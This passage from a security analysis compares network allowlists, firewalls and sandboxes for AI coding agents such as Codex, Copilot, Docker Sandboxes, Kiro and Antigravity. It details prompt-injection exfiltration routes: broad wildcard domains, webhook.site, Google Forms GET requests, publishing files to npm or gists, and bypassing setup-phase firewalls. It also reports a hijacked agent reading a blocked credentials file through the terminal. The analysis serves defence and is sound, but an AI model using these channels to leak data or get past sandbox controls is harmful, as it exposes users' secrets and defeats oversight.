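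Anthropic says isolation should be stronger when the user is less able to oversee the agent. The Enterprise default fits this principle well, since office workers cannot judge shell commands and their administrators can open the network where necessary. The API default for Managed Agents is harder to justify. Developers understand the risk better than most users, but these agents often run with nobody watching, and by default the service does not pause for approval before running a command. The current example restricts the network, but if a developer leaves out the networking setting, the agent can reach almost the whole internet.

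## OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot: different rules for setup and for the agent

A coding task usually needs the network most at the start, when a script installs the packages the project depends on. Two widely used coding agents restrict network access much less during this setup stage than while the agent is working. In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, the setup script has full internet access, but the agent has none by default. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent works behind a firewall that does not cover setup steps.

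### Setup and agent phases in Codex cloud

OpenAI's *Cloud environments* gives the order of a task:

1. Codex creates a container and copies the project into it.
2. Codex runs the setup script, which has full internet access.
3. Codex applies the internet setting for the agent, which is off unless the user has changed it.
4. The agent edits code and runs commands in a loop.
5. Codex shows the user its answer and the changed files, which the user can turn into a pull request.

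Suppose the developer from the earlier example pastes the stranger's bug report into a Codex cloud task. The setup script installs the test packages before the model reads the report. If the agent then follows hidden instructions in the report and tries to send a file to an outside server, the request fails because the agent has no internet access by default. This is stricter than the default in Claude Code's cloud sessions, where the agent starts with an allowlist of about 200 entries.

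Codex divides credentials in a similar way. A setup script may need a password to download packages from a company's private registry, so the user can store the password as a "secret". Codex gives secrets only to setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so a key stored as a variable stays readable to the agent. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) warns that setup scripts can also leave sensitive information in the environment. For example, a script can write the registry password to a configuration file.

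All outbound internet traffic in both phases passes through a proxy that OpenAI runs. Programs have to connect through this proxy, which can be a nuisance. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user could not get tests to reach an outside service even with internet access on. Another user explained that the Node program had to be configured to use the proxy. The failure is also reassuring, because it suggests that a program cannot bypass the proxy just by trying to connect directly.

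### The presets and the read-only option

A user who turns on internet access for the agent chooses one of three starting lists. PromptArmor has rated the risk of each:

| Preset | What the agent can reach | PromptArmor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only domains the user adds | Medium |
| Common dependencies | 71 domains, plus any the user adds | High |
| All | Any domain | Critical |

These ratings are PromptArmor's judgment. The None option gets "medium" because its safety depends on the domains the user adds. The Common dependencies option covers package registries and code hosts, but also very broad domains such as google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com. PromptArmor singles out azure.com, which Rehberger used to take data out of Codex. The attack still worked in May 2026, according to PromptArmor. PromptArmor recommends leaving internet access off, or starting from None with a separate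 environment for each kind of work.

The user can also restrict the agent to three HTTP methods: GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which asks what a server supports. This blocks methods that submit data, such as POST and PUT. In OpenAI's example of the leaked commit message, the script uses POST. With Common dependencies selected and the option on, several requests would turn out as follows:

| What the agent attempts | Method | Result |
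|---|---|---|
| Download a package from PyPI | GET | Allowed |
| Send the commit message to an unlisted server | POST | Blocked by both rules |
| Submit a private file to a listed host | POST | Blocked by the method rule |
| Open a page on a listed host, with an access key in the address | GET | Allowed |

The last request counts as a read, but the full address reaches the server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so an attacker who can see those logs can read whatever the address contained. An access key fits in one address, but a large file would take many requests, so the option makes bulk theft slower and easier to notice.

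The attack works on a listed host only if the attacker can see the request there. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives Google Forms as an example of a service that can pass data to an attacker through a GET request.

Codex's method option checks the kind of request but not what the address contains. OpenAI uses a stricter test when ChatGPT opens links. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if an independent web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address. An address containing a user's key would almost certainly fail this test. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites inadequate for this purpose, partly because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

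The option also blocks some harmless work. Git normally uses POST when it downloads code over HTTPS, so an agent limited to the three methods may be unable to fetch from a code host on its list. This matters little for a task that needs only package downloads.

Each list belongs to an environment, and users configure their own environments. When someone starts Codex from Slack or from Linear, a tool for tracking software tasks, Codex selects the environment. PromptArmor warns that injected text in the request could steer Codex toward an environment with more sensitive data or looser network rules. Locking down one environment therefore gives little protection if the same user has left another open.

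### Codex on the developer's own machine

Local Codex also starts with the network off. In its default mode, workspace-write, commands can change project files but need approval to use the network. Network access is riskier locally than in the cloud because more data could be stolen. PromptArmor notes that the desktop app can read any file on the user's computer, even in its most restrictive permissions mode, whereas the cloud agent gets only the project files supplied to it.

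Two settings control the network, and their names make them easy to confuse. As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains, network_access decides whether commands can use the network at all, and network_proxy decides whether rules apply once they can:

| network_access | network_proxy | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | Nothing without approval |
| On | Off | Any host |
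| On | On | Only hosts that the user's rules allow |

A developer who turns on only the first setting, perhaps to fix a failed download, gives every command unrestricted access. The proxy denies by default, so with no rules it allows no outside host. A rule that denies a host overrides any rule that allows it.

Codex runs this proxy on the developer's machine and sets the environment variables that direct programs to it, according to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026). The proxy also has a "limited" mode that allows the same three read methods as the cloud option. According to the instructions for a repackaged version, *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.3* (docs.rs), this mode blocks encrypted requests unless the proxy can decrypt them.

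Like OpenShell, the Codex proxy refuses hostnames that resolve to private addresses. It looks up each host before allowing the connection, but someone who controls a domain could change its address between the lookup and the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenAI acknowledges that its check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and tells users who expect hostile domains to add controls at a lower level of the network.

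Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, it takes results from an index OpenAI maintains and does not open live pages, which gives attackers less chance to put new instructions in front of the model. If the user runs Codex without a sandbox ("full access"), search switches to live results by default. Users can take on the risks of both live search and no sandbox without noticing, because the name "full access" doesn't indicate a change to search.

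### The policy OpenAI applies to its own staff

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) published parts of the configuration that it uses for its own employees. Administrators set these rules, and employees cannot override them:

| Control | OpenAI's setting |
|---|---|
| Domains allowed automatically | login.microsoftonline.com and all subdomains of openai.com |
| Domains always blocked | pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text |
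| Unfamiliar domains | Need approval |
| Web search | OpenAI's index only |
| Sandbox | Read-only or workspace-write; no full access |

This list is much shorter than Common dependencies, which suggests that OpenAI prefers to grant access as needed instead of opening every host a developer might want. OpenAI also uses Auto-review, in which a second AI agent, instead of a person, examines a request and can approve it if the risk is low or the user has given enough authorization.

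Codex can also reach sites that are not on the domain list, because OpenAI has separate rules that let common commands run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI's examples include viewing pull requests with GitHub's command-line tool. Codex can therefore read from GitHub even though github.com is not an allowed domain, and pull requests may contain text from strangers. An auditor would have to read the command rules together with the domain rules.

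Two of the settings, as published, are broader than they need to be. OpenAI allows local connections so that Codex can use services on the developer's own machine. According to its documentation, the setting it uses opens local and private addresses more widely, and a rule for "localhost" would be enough for one local target. The entry for openai.com's subdomains includes OpenAI's API, which raises the same question as Anthropic's Files API case, whether an attacker's key could work there. OpenAI requires employees to log in to Codex through its company workspace, but that doesn't control which key a command might send, and the published policy mentions no check on such keys.

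OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a cloud service that administrators can use to send these rules to each employee's Codex installation. If Codex has no valid saved copy of the rules and cannot download one, it continues without the cloud rules, an arrangement OpenAI calls "best-effort." A company that needs the restrictions to hold should also install them directly on its machines, because Codex combines rules from both sources.

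Even then, employees may be able to add their own allowed domains unless administrators use a separate setting to make their list exclusive. OpenAI logs the proxy's decisions and uses another AI agent to help its security team investigate alerts. This may reveal a bad exception after the fact.

### Copilot cloud agent's firewall

Copilot cloud agent runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. By default, a firewall limits the agent's internet access to two groups of hosts. The firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to communicate with GitHub. It also allows the hosts on a recommended allowlist, unless users turn the list off.

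The recommended list covers operating system packages, container images, package registries for a dozen or so programming languages, and web certificate authorities. It also includes hosts that supply browsers for Playwright, a tool for automated web testing. The full list in GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist reference, has about 215 entries.

That is three times as many as OpenAI's Common dependencies, but the number of entries is a poor measure of access because one broad domain can permit more than many narrow entries. GitHub often names one server or even one folder, such as the folder on Google's storage service that holds packages for the Dart language, while OpenAI's list includes the broad domain azure.com. GitHub's list also has broad entries, including every subdomain of githubusercontent.com, where files from any public GitHub project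 are available.

Users can add two kinds of entry. A domain entry covers the domain and all its subdomains, whereas in local Codex a plain domain matches only itself. A URL entry can restrict the agent to one folder on a host. A company with a shared package server could use a URL entry to give the agent access to one project's packages but not the others.

When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning can help a reviewer find a missing package host or notice an attack. If the bug report had contained an instruction to contact a strange server, the reviewer would see the attempt next to the code changes. But the firewall gives no warning about requests it allows, so the agent may have sent data to a permitted host even when the pull request has no warning.

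**Organization controls.** Until April 2026, the administrators of each repository (a project's code store on GitHub) configured its firewall separately. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* then introduced four controls for a whole organization:

- turn the firewall on or off everywhere
- turn the recommended allowlist on or off everywhere
- add hosts that every repository may use
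- decide whether repositories may add their own hosts

By default, GitHub leaves these decisions to each repository, so the April change adds no protection until an organization changes the settings. The organization's custom list can only add allowed hosts, so a security team that wants a short, fixed list has to force the firewall on, turn off the recommended list and forbid repositories from adding entries. GitHub now provides similar settings for Copilot code review, but they are in a separate section and have to be changed separately.

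### What Copilot's firewall does not cover

GitHub acknowledges gaps in the firewall. The most important is that it covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands, so it does not cover MCP servers. In the bug-fix example, the firewall would check the destination if the agent tried to send a private file with a shell command, but not if the agent passed the file to an MCP server that could post messages.

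Setup steps, which a team can write to install packages and prepare the environment before Copilot starts work, are outside the firewall too. GitHub's wording also excludes processes that a setup step starts from the firewall, so a test server left running after setup may keep unrestricted access while the agent works. If the agent could make that server fetch an address, it could bypass the allowlist. Teams should check which programs are still running when setup ends.

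The firewall also works only within the GitHub Actions environment, so it does not cover Copilot sessions on a developer's laptop. GitHub has a separate sandbox that covers only those local sessions. The ilsoftware.it article *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale* describes it as a public preview with network rules for each project.

GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall even for the processes it covers, and that the firewall is not a comprehensive security solution. GitHub does not explain how a bypass might work, so customers cannot judge how much effort it would take. The firewall is still useful against ordinary mistakes and unsophisticated injections, but it would be unwise to give Copilot access to valuable credentials and rely on the firewall to stop them from leaking.

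### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub also offers Agentic Workflows, a system for automated jobs such as updating documentation or writing tests. The user describes the job in a file, and a compiler turns it into a GitHub Actions job with set permissions. Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini can run it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read data it should not and misuse any channel it has, a much stricter assumption than the one behind the Copilot firewall.

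According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, a workflow with no network setting gets a set of allowed hosts called "defaults". It covers basic infrastructure such as certificates, Ubuntu packages, common package mirrors and Microsoft sources. Each model's command-line program also has a built-in list of the hosts it needs to log in and operate.

The author can allow more by naming individual domains or whole ecosystems. The entry "python" allows the Python package hosts, "node" allows the JavaScript ones, and "containers" allows several container image registries. The author can also block a domain or ecosystem, which overrides any entry that allows it.

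GitHub encourages authors to use the ecosystem names. By default, its compiler warns authors who list pypi.org and recommends "python" instead. The ecosystem name is easier to maintain because GitHub updates the hosts behind it, but it also opens hosts the job may not need, such as those of Conda, a different Python package system. On the same page, GitHub recommends allowing only what a job needs, which conflicts with its advice to use ecosystem names. An author who knows a job needs only PyPI can reasonably ignore the warning.

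The firewall's design document, GitHub's *Security Architecture*, follows a request to api.github.com through these steps:

1. A program in the agent's container opens a connection on port 443.
2. Rules in the container redirect the connection to Squid, a long-established proxy program that runs in a separate container. The redirection works even if the program ignores proxy settings.
3. Squid reads the hostname at the start of the encrypted connection. It checks the blocked domains first and then the allowed ones.
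4. If the host is allowed, Squid passes the encrypted traffic along unread. Otherwise it refuses the connection.

Rules on the machine that runs the containers then drop any traffic that bypasses Squid, including traffic from any containers the agent starts. If Squid crashes, the agent loses its connection instead of gaining a direct one. Someone with full control of the machine could remove the rules, but GitHub reasons that such a person could already read the secrets there.

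This is connection-level control. GitHub chose not to decrypt all traffic by default, partly because some programs accept only a specific certificate. An author can turn on decryption for a workflow that needs rules for particular paths. The firewall then creates a new certificate for each run, valid for at most a day.

GitHub also limits the agent to trusted DNS servers, which translate hostnames into addresses, so that it cannot hide data in a lookup sent directly to an attacker's server. The data can still reach the attacker, because a trusted server normally forwards an unfamiliar lookup to the server responsible for that domain, which the attacker may run.

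The agent's lack of credentials makes up for some of these weaknesses. A separate proxy holds the model key, and a gateway holds the keys for MCP servers. The agent can read from GitHub but cannot write to it directly. Instead, it submits proposed comments or pull requests to a holding area. After the agent exits, GitHub's system checks them against the author's limits, removes secrets and unwanted links, and then makes the changes. An injected instruction to post a private file as a comment would therefore have to get past these checks.

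This system addresses the gap in Copilot's firewall by running MCP servers in their own containers with their own network lists. However, GitHub warns that the model proxy does not separately authenticate arbitrary code running in the agent's container. Such code cannot read the model's key but may be able to make calls with it, much as a hijacked NemoClaw agent can keep spending the user's money through an approved route.

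### What an attacker gains by influencing setup

Codex cloud has the sharpest division between the two phases, and it shows best why an attacker might prefer setup:

| | Setup phase | Agent phase |
|---|---|---|
| Likely way in | A malicious package or a changed setup script | Instructions in a bug report, web page or code file |
| Internet access | Full | Off by default |
| Stored secrets | Available | Removed |
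| How long the effect can last | Up to 12 hours in a saved container | The current task, plus any changes that people merge |

Setup is a more valuable target for an attacker than the agent phase, but it is usually harder to reach. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project, while changing a setup script requires permission to edit the environment. Packages are the weak point in setup because installing one often means running a stranger's code, which can do harm without fooling a model.

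The LiteLLM compromise illustrates the difference. Suppose a Codex environment installed the latest version of LiteLLM while the malicious packages were on PyPI. If the malicious code ran during setup, it could read the stored secrets and send them to the attacker's server. If the code first ran in the agent phase, Codex would already have removed the secrets, and the connection would fail.

Codex also saves the prepared container for up to 12 hours to make later tasks start faster, so the malicious package could remain in use after PyPI had deleted it. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares the saved container, and one bad installation could affect a whole team. A user who learns of a compromised package should both correct the setup script and reset the saved container.

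An attacker who can reach only the agent may still affect setup indirectly. A hijacked agent could add a malicious package to the project's list of dependencies as part of its fix. The agent could not install the package while offline, but if a reviewer merged the change, the next setup run would install it with full internet access. Reviewers should therefore examine new dependencies as carefully as new code.

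When Codex reuses a saved container, it switches to the new task's branch and can run a maintenance script before it applies the agent's internet setting. If that script installs whatever packages the branch lists, the branch's author can influence what runs before the setting takes effect, even if nobody has merged the branch. This is a good reason not to run such a script on code from strangers.

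GitLab's agent platform has a similar weakness because it runs setup scripts outside the sandbox, where they can read every environment variable, including the login token of the user who started the job. Someone who can edit the setup file can therefore affect what runs under other people's accounts. GitLab reads the file only from the project's default branch and recommends requiring a security reviewer to approve any change to it. Administrators can also have GitLab stop a job if the sandbox cannot start, but GitLab says it cannot guarantee complete isolation because of setup scripts and custom container images.

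There are still strong practical reasons to leave network access open during setup. A project may need packages from several languages, system libraries and a browser for testing, and each installer may contact hosts the developer has never heard of. The 215 entries on Copilot's list give some idea of how many hosts may be involved. OpenAI tells users that finding the right domains can take trial and error. One reason GitHub gives for letting agents in Agentic Workflows use tools already installed on the host machine is that installing them in the agent's container would require allowing more destinations.

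Setup commands are also more predictable than an agent's commands. A person normally chooses them in advance, so they don't change in response to text in a bug report. If they use the network to install everything the task needs, the agent can then work offline.

On balance, Codex's arrangement is a better default than giving the agent a long allowlist throughout the task, because prompt injection is the easier attack for a stranger to attempt. But most setup scripts don't need full internet access. Codex's proxy already carries traffic from both phases, so OpenAI could probably offer an allowlist for setup too. Until then, a developer can reduce the risk by pinning each package's version and hash, and by giving the setup script a download-only registry password.

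## What commonly allowed hosts let an agent do

The published default lists are long, but most entries belong to a few kinds of host. The kind of host largely determines what a hijacked agent could do with it, so grouping the hosts by kind makes the lists much easier to judge.

### The kinds of host on the default lists

An attacker who can open an account on an allowed host can receive stolen data there, especially if the host accepts uploads. If anyone can publish content on the host, malicious code or new instructions can enter the sandbox through it. A rule that allows only GET requests helps much less if the attacker can see the URLs the agent requests, because URLs can carry data.

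The table applies these tests to hosts from Anthropic's default list for cloud sessions and OpenAI's Common dependencies preset.

| Kind of host | Examples | Can outsiders open accounts? | Accepts uploads? | Serves content anyone can write? | Does a GET-only rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system archives | archive.ubuntu.com | Not to publish there | Not from the public | No | There is little to block |
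| Package registries | registry.npmjs.org, pypi.org | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against publishing; no, against malicious packages |
| Code hosts | github.com, gitlab.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against posting, but it can break git downloads |
| Cloud platforms and storage | *.amazonaws.com, azure.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only partly, because customers can log the addresses requested |
| Telemetry services | *.sentry.io, *.datadoghq.com | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Mostly |
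| Vendor APIs | api.anthropic.com | Yes | Often | Usually not | It would block model calls too |

PromptArmor describes how an agent compromised by prompt injection could misuse several commonly allowed hosts. Anyone with a free npm account can publish a package, so the agent could publish private files as a package. On GitHub, it could put them in a public repository or a gist, a page for sharing snippets of code. The attacker could also use GitHub to send the agent further instructions.

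The exact hostname matters for some registries. Anthropic's list omits upload.pypi.org, the separate host where PyPI takes uploads, but includes test.pypi.org, a practice copy of the registry where anyone can publish. Both vendors also list ppa.launchpad.net, which looks like another Ubuntu archive but serves packages from any registered user.

Anthropic's GitHub proxy, which limits API requests to the session's attached repositories, does not handle raw.githubusercontent.com. That host serves files from public projects and is on the default allowlist, so a hijacked agent can still read instructions that a stranger has posted there.

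Telemetry services collect logs and error reports from running programs, and Anthropic's list includes Datadog, Sentry, Honeycomb and Statsig. A key in the request typically determines which customer receives the data, so an attacker could supply their own key to have the data sent to their account. PromptArmor gives no example of such an attack, but it warns that any service accepting authenticated writes can leak data if the attacker supplies the credentials. OpenAI's preset contains none of these hosts, which suggests that builds seldom need them and that they should be easy to remove.

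### A wildcard covers every customer

Suppose the developer's team keeps test files on Amazon's S3 service, in a bucket (a storage container) named team-tests. Its address, team-tests.s3.amazonaws.com, matches *.amazonaws.com on Anthropic's list. A bucket that an attacker rents also matches, because the wildcard shows only that Amazon runs the servers, not which customer owns the storage.

An allowlist can limit an agent to one S3 bucket by naming the exact host, because each bucket can have its own hostname. Vercel, a cloud hosting company with its own agent sandbox, points out that domain rules can be this narrow. Google's storage can be harder to restrict by hostname. In an example from Google's *Environments in managed agents*, the agent lists a bucket's files through storage.googleapis.com, which does not include the bucket's name. To allow only that bucket, a proxy would have to check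 the URL path.

| Rule | Developer's bucket | Attacker's bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Host *.amazonaws.com | Allowed | Allowed |
| Host team-tests.s3.amazonaws.com | Allowed | Blocked |
| Host storage.googleapis.com | Allowed | Allowed |
| Host storage.googleapis.com, with only the team-tests bucket's paths | Allowed | Blocked |

A rule that allows a host by name is simpler to enforce because the proxy does not have to decrypt traffic. But without decryption, the proxy cannot detect domain fronting, which means reaching one host under another's name. Docker warns that domain fronting may get past its filter.

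Johann Rehberger's attack on Codex used this kind of broad match. According to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, he searched the 71 domains in OpenAI's preset for one an attacker could use, and azure.com stood out. Customers who rent a virtual machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can give it a name ending in cloudapp.azure.com, which Microsoft's *Azure domains* lists among the addresses for these machines.

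A virtual machine is more useful to an attacker than a storage bucket, because it can run a program that sends the hijacked agent new commands. OpenAI still had azure.com on the preset in September 2026.

The azure.com entry covered subdomains, so the google.com entry on the same list probably covers docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms. Codex's read-only option would not reliably prevent a leak there. In January 2026, Willison described a similar flaw in the email service Superhuman, which allowed images from docs.google.com. An attempt to load an "image" could save private text to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the flaw as a high-priority incident and fixed it.

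### Docker's three policies

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents in isolation, asks the user to choose a policy at first start. Docker's *Policies* describes the options:

| Policy | What the sandbox can reach |
|---|---|
| Open | Any host |
| Balanced | AI providers' APIs, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services |
| Locked Down | Nothing until the user allows it, including model providers' APIs |

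Locked Down is stricter than NemoClaw's Restricted tier or the None setting in Claude Code's cloud sessions, which both keep the model reachable. An agent that depends on a cloud model cannot work under Locked Down until someone allows the model's host. This is inconvenient, but it makes the user decide whether to trust that host instead of inheriting the vendor's decision.

Docker has since loosened the Locked Down policy. Its later instructions say that an allow rule can come from the user or from a "kit", a package that sets up a particular agent. Docker's built-in kits can add the API hosts their agents need. A Locked Down sandbox may therefore still have connections, which the user can check for in the active rules.

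Docker's *Local policy* says that since version 0.35.0, Balanced has also allowed a wildcard for Azure Blob Storage and the domains of Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. PromptArmor gives that wildcard as an example of one that covers any Azure customer, including an attacker.

A developer who needs one Azure storage account can't block the others by adding a deny rule for the wildcard. That would block the needed account too, because in Docker's system a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, however specific the allow rule is. The developer would have to remove the broad allow rule, or start from Locked Down and add the one account. Docker's rules name hosts and ports, not paths, so they can't limit access to a single project on github.com. Docker warns that allowing github.com gives access to anything users post there.

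The cloud versions have different defaults. Docker said in August 2026 that on its agent platform, new accounts deny all destinations when no allow rule exists, but older accounts allow them all. Adding one allow rule to an older account blocks every other host. Deleting that rule lets the sandbox reach any destination again except those that a deny rule blocks.

Policies on this platform are also cumulative. An administrator who selects both Open and Balanced gets Open's unrestricted access, because Balanced only adds more allow rules. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* states that cloud sandboxes do not use the network rules on the user's own machine, so someone who has restricted a local sandbox must set the cloud policy separately.

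### Kiro's "Common dependencies"

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, offers three levels of network access in its web version, plus custom lists:

- **Connections access only** lets the agent copy repositories from GitHub and GitLab, and open and update pull requests.
- **Common dependencies** adds package registries and development tools.
- **Open internet** removes the restrictions.

Kiro recommends the first level for tasks that need no outside packages. This is sensible, though a hijacked agent might still put private text in a pull request that outsiders can read.

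Of the 73 entries in the Common dependencies list, 71 are identical to OpenAI's preset of the same name. The other two are amazonaws.com and aws.amazon.com. The match is too close to be a coincidence, so either one company copied the other's list or both used the same source. Two vendors allowing azure.com is therefore not evidence that two security teams independently judged it safe.

Kiro's built-in entries very likely cover subdomains, so amazonaws.com would let an agent reach every customer's S3 storage. In Kiro's custom lists, a plain domain matches only itself, and a leading dot adds its subdomains. The built-in entries have no leading dot, but if the same rule applied to them, pythonhosted.org would not cover files.pythonhosted.org, where PyPI keeps its packages, and Python package installations would fail.

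A user cannot tell from the list alone whether an entry also covers subdomains, and platforms differ on this. In Docker's rules, example.com never covers subdomains. Anyone who copies a list from one platform to another should check how the new one matches names.

### Antigravity and the request-logging site

Google Antigravity is a code editor with an agent that can control a browser. In November 2025, soon after its release, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* demonstrated an attack through a web page. The user asked the agent to follow an online integration guide, in which the attacker had hidden instructions in tiny type. The agent collected code and credentials, put them in a web address and opened it in the browser. A default setting was supposed to keep the agent from reading the credentials file, but the agent read it with a terminal command.

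Google's default allowlist for the browser included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Developers use the site for testing, which may be why Google listed it. It is one of the worst sites to allow, because an attacker can use it to collect data through a single GET request, without exploiting any flaw in the site.

At the time, Google mostly responded by warning users. Antigravity's setup included a notice about data theft, and PromptArmor did not report the attack privately because Google had already said it knew of such risks. According to Willison (2025), another researcher had reported that data could be leaked through images, and Google had classed this as intended behavior.

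Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Google then began listing known problems publicly and said it was working on fixes. In a Hacker News discussion copied on Brian Lovin's site, Willison noted that Google would not pay rewards for reports of these problems.

A warning is reasonable for a risk that nobody can yet remove, but Google could have quickly deleted one entry from a list. PromptArmor also fairly objects to relying on users to watch the agent. Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background, and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for review.

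By May 2026, Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* described two checks. Google's servers compare each hostname with a list of dangerous sites, and the browser refuses to open a site if that check is unavailable. The browser also checks a local allowlist, which the user can fill with Google's default entries during setup. If a site is not on the allowlist, the browser asks the user whether to allow it permanently. The document does not show the default entries, so a user who accepts them would need to open the allowlist file to see whether it includes webhook.site. The list of dangerous sites may not catch webhook.site, because the site itself is legitimate.

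Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* gives the defaults for business customers as of August 2026. Browser access is off. If an administrator turns it on, the agent can open any URL until the administrator supplies a list of allowed ones. That list applies only to the browser. Terminal commands run without review and outside a sandbox by default, so an administrator who restricts only the browser leaves the terminal as a simpler way for the agent to send data out.

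0DIN's *Faking the pipeline data exfiltration in Google Antigravity* showed in June 2026 that displaying an image from an attacker's server could also leak a key. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, from November 2026, describes stricter, fixed rules outside the model that limit which addresses its Gemini agents can open, but it does not mention Antigravity.

### Why vendors allow so much

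The main argument for a broad allowlist is that software builds fail without one. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code cloud session does not start if its setup script exits with an error, which can happen when a package fails to download. A missing host can therefore prevent the agent from doing any work, and the user may not know which host to add.

Without a broad list, developers may also end up using no list at all. A developer whose build keeps failing is likely to choose Open or All. Even Kiro's list of 73 domains is considerably more restrictive than that. OpenAI now advises users to start from its preset, which is known to work, and narrow it as needed.

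This is a good argument for listing package registries, but a much weaker one for *.amazonaws.com or azure.com. Some builds download files from cloud storage, but those users could add the specific host they need. Including the wildcard by default gives every other user the same exposure for no benefit. The advice to narrow the list later is sound, but people have little reason to do so once their build works.

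### Narrower ways to keep builds working

A company can replace most public registries with a **private mirror**, its own server with copies of the packages it needs. Anthropic's example of a custom allowlist includes one, and the user can leave out the default list. The agent then needs one host in place of those registries, and outsiders cannot open accounts on it. The company should give the agent an account that can only download.

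A mirror can also protect against malicious packages if it delays new versions. Even a one-day delay would have kept out the two malicious releases of LiteLLM. A mirror that copies each package on first request, without a delay, would have let them through. Someone also has to maintain the mirror and make it reachable from the vendor's cloud, which is reasonable for a company but too much for a developer fixing one bug.

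Path rules work better for code hosts and storage, where the path usually identifies the project or bucket, than for services that identify the customer by a key. For those services, the proxy needs to accept only a token bound to the user's account, as Anthropic's proxy has done in Cowork since the Files API case.

Google's managed agents offer part of this, because the egress proxy can act as a credential broker for a particular domain. To bind the agent to one account, however, the proxy must also replace or reject any other credential the agent sends, and Google does not say whether it does. For storage, a rule that names the permitted bucket is safer than controlling credentials, because an attacker can set up a bucket that accepts uploads without one.

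**Per-task lists** reduce how many hosts are open at once. In Google's managed agents, a developer can supply new network rules with each request. These replace the old rules but leave installed packages and files in place. The developer could allow PyPI for installation, then remove it before the agent reads the stranger's bug report. One of Google's examples is a poor model for this because it lists GitHub and PyPI, then adds an asterisk that allows every other host.

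The same approach was harder in Claude Code's cloud sessions, as described in the earlier edition of Anthropic's instructions. Changing the allowed hosts made the setup script run again, presumably with the new list, so removing a registry after installation could make the next setup fail.

Someone still has to work out which hosts a task needs. Docker's *Org policy recipes*, a draft from June 2026, offers small lists of hosts for common workflows. Docker deliberately made these lists narrower than Balanced, and administrators can combine and trim them. Docker's sandbox also logs each host it contacts and how often. The developer could run the project's tests once under Balanced, on trusted code and with no private data in the sandbox, then use the log to write a shorter list for the real task.

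## Tool providers: connectors, MCP servers and skill marketplaces

An allowlist covers only the traffic that passes through the sandbox's proxy. Many of an agent's tools run outside the sandbox, so their providers can receive the user's data and send back instructions without being on the list.

### Where a tool call goes

Suppose the developer from the earlier example connects the agent to the team's issue tracker through an MCP server, so that it can look for related bugs. Which rules apply to the tracker depends on where that server runs. Anthropic's products use three routes:

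| Where the tool runs or connects from | Example | Does the sandbox's allowlist apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | A server that the project itself lists, in a Claude Code cloud session | Yes |
| The user's machine | A local server in Claude Desktop | No |
| Anthropic's servers | A connector, which links Claude to a remote MCP server | No |

Claude Code's cloud sessions load the MCP servers named in a project's .mcp.json file, so a stranger's project can supply tools as well as code. These servers at least share the session's network and its allowlist.

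Connector traffic does not pass through the sandbox's proxy. Anthropic tells users that a connector works in a cloud session without an entry under allowed domains because its traffic travels through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* describes the same route for Claude Desktop and Cowork, even when they run on the user's own computer. Blocking an issue tracker's host on a developer's laptop would therefore not block the connector. If a bug report told the agent to paste a private file into a tracker comment and the agent complied, Anthropic's servers would make the call, and the sandbox's proxy could not block it.

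This route protects a remote connector's login tokens because Anthropic keeps them in its own vault, where code in the sandbox cannot read them. But the user's network controls no longer cover the tool. Anthropic also sees the traffic, and states that its telemetry includes everything passed into a tool call and everything the server returns.

A remote server normally needs a public address, but Anthropic is previewing "MCP tunnels" for servers on a private network. The company that owns the network runs software that opens an outbound connection to Anthropic, and Claude's requests reach the server through that connection. The firewall needs no inbound rule, so a security team that reviews only inbound rules would miss this path.

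Cowork originally ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed a database or other program on the user's computer. It now treats a local server like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which ones to permit. As a result, the virtual machine confines the code the agent writes but not the local servers it calls. Codex's sandbox and Copilot's firewall have the same gap.

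Managed Agents also lets developers define custom tools that run in their own applications. Pluto Security warns that none of the sandbox's protections apply there, so the application has to treat every input as untrusted and check it.

### Who wrote the tool, and when the agent asks

The simplest way to grade tools is by who wrote them. When Pluto examined Managed Agents in April 2026, the service ran its eight built-in tools automatically but required approval before using an MCP tool. Pluto considered this the one good default it found, because Anthropic had vetted the built-in tools and could not vet MCP tools.

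The rule is a sensible way to sort tools by origin, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. The built-in bash tool could run any command without approval, while a simple search of the issue tracker needed approval. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could have used bash to send data out, particularly since the service's network was open by default.

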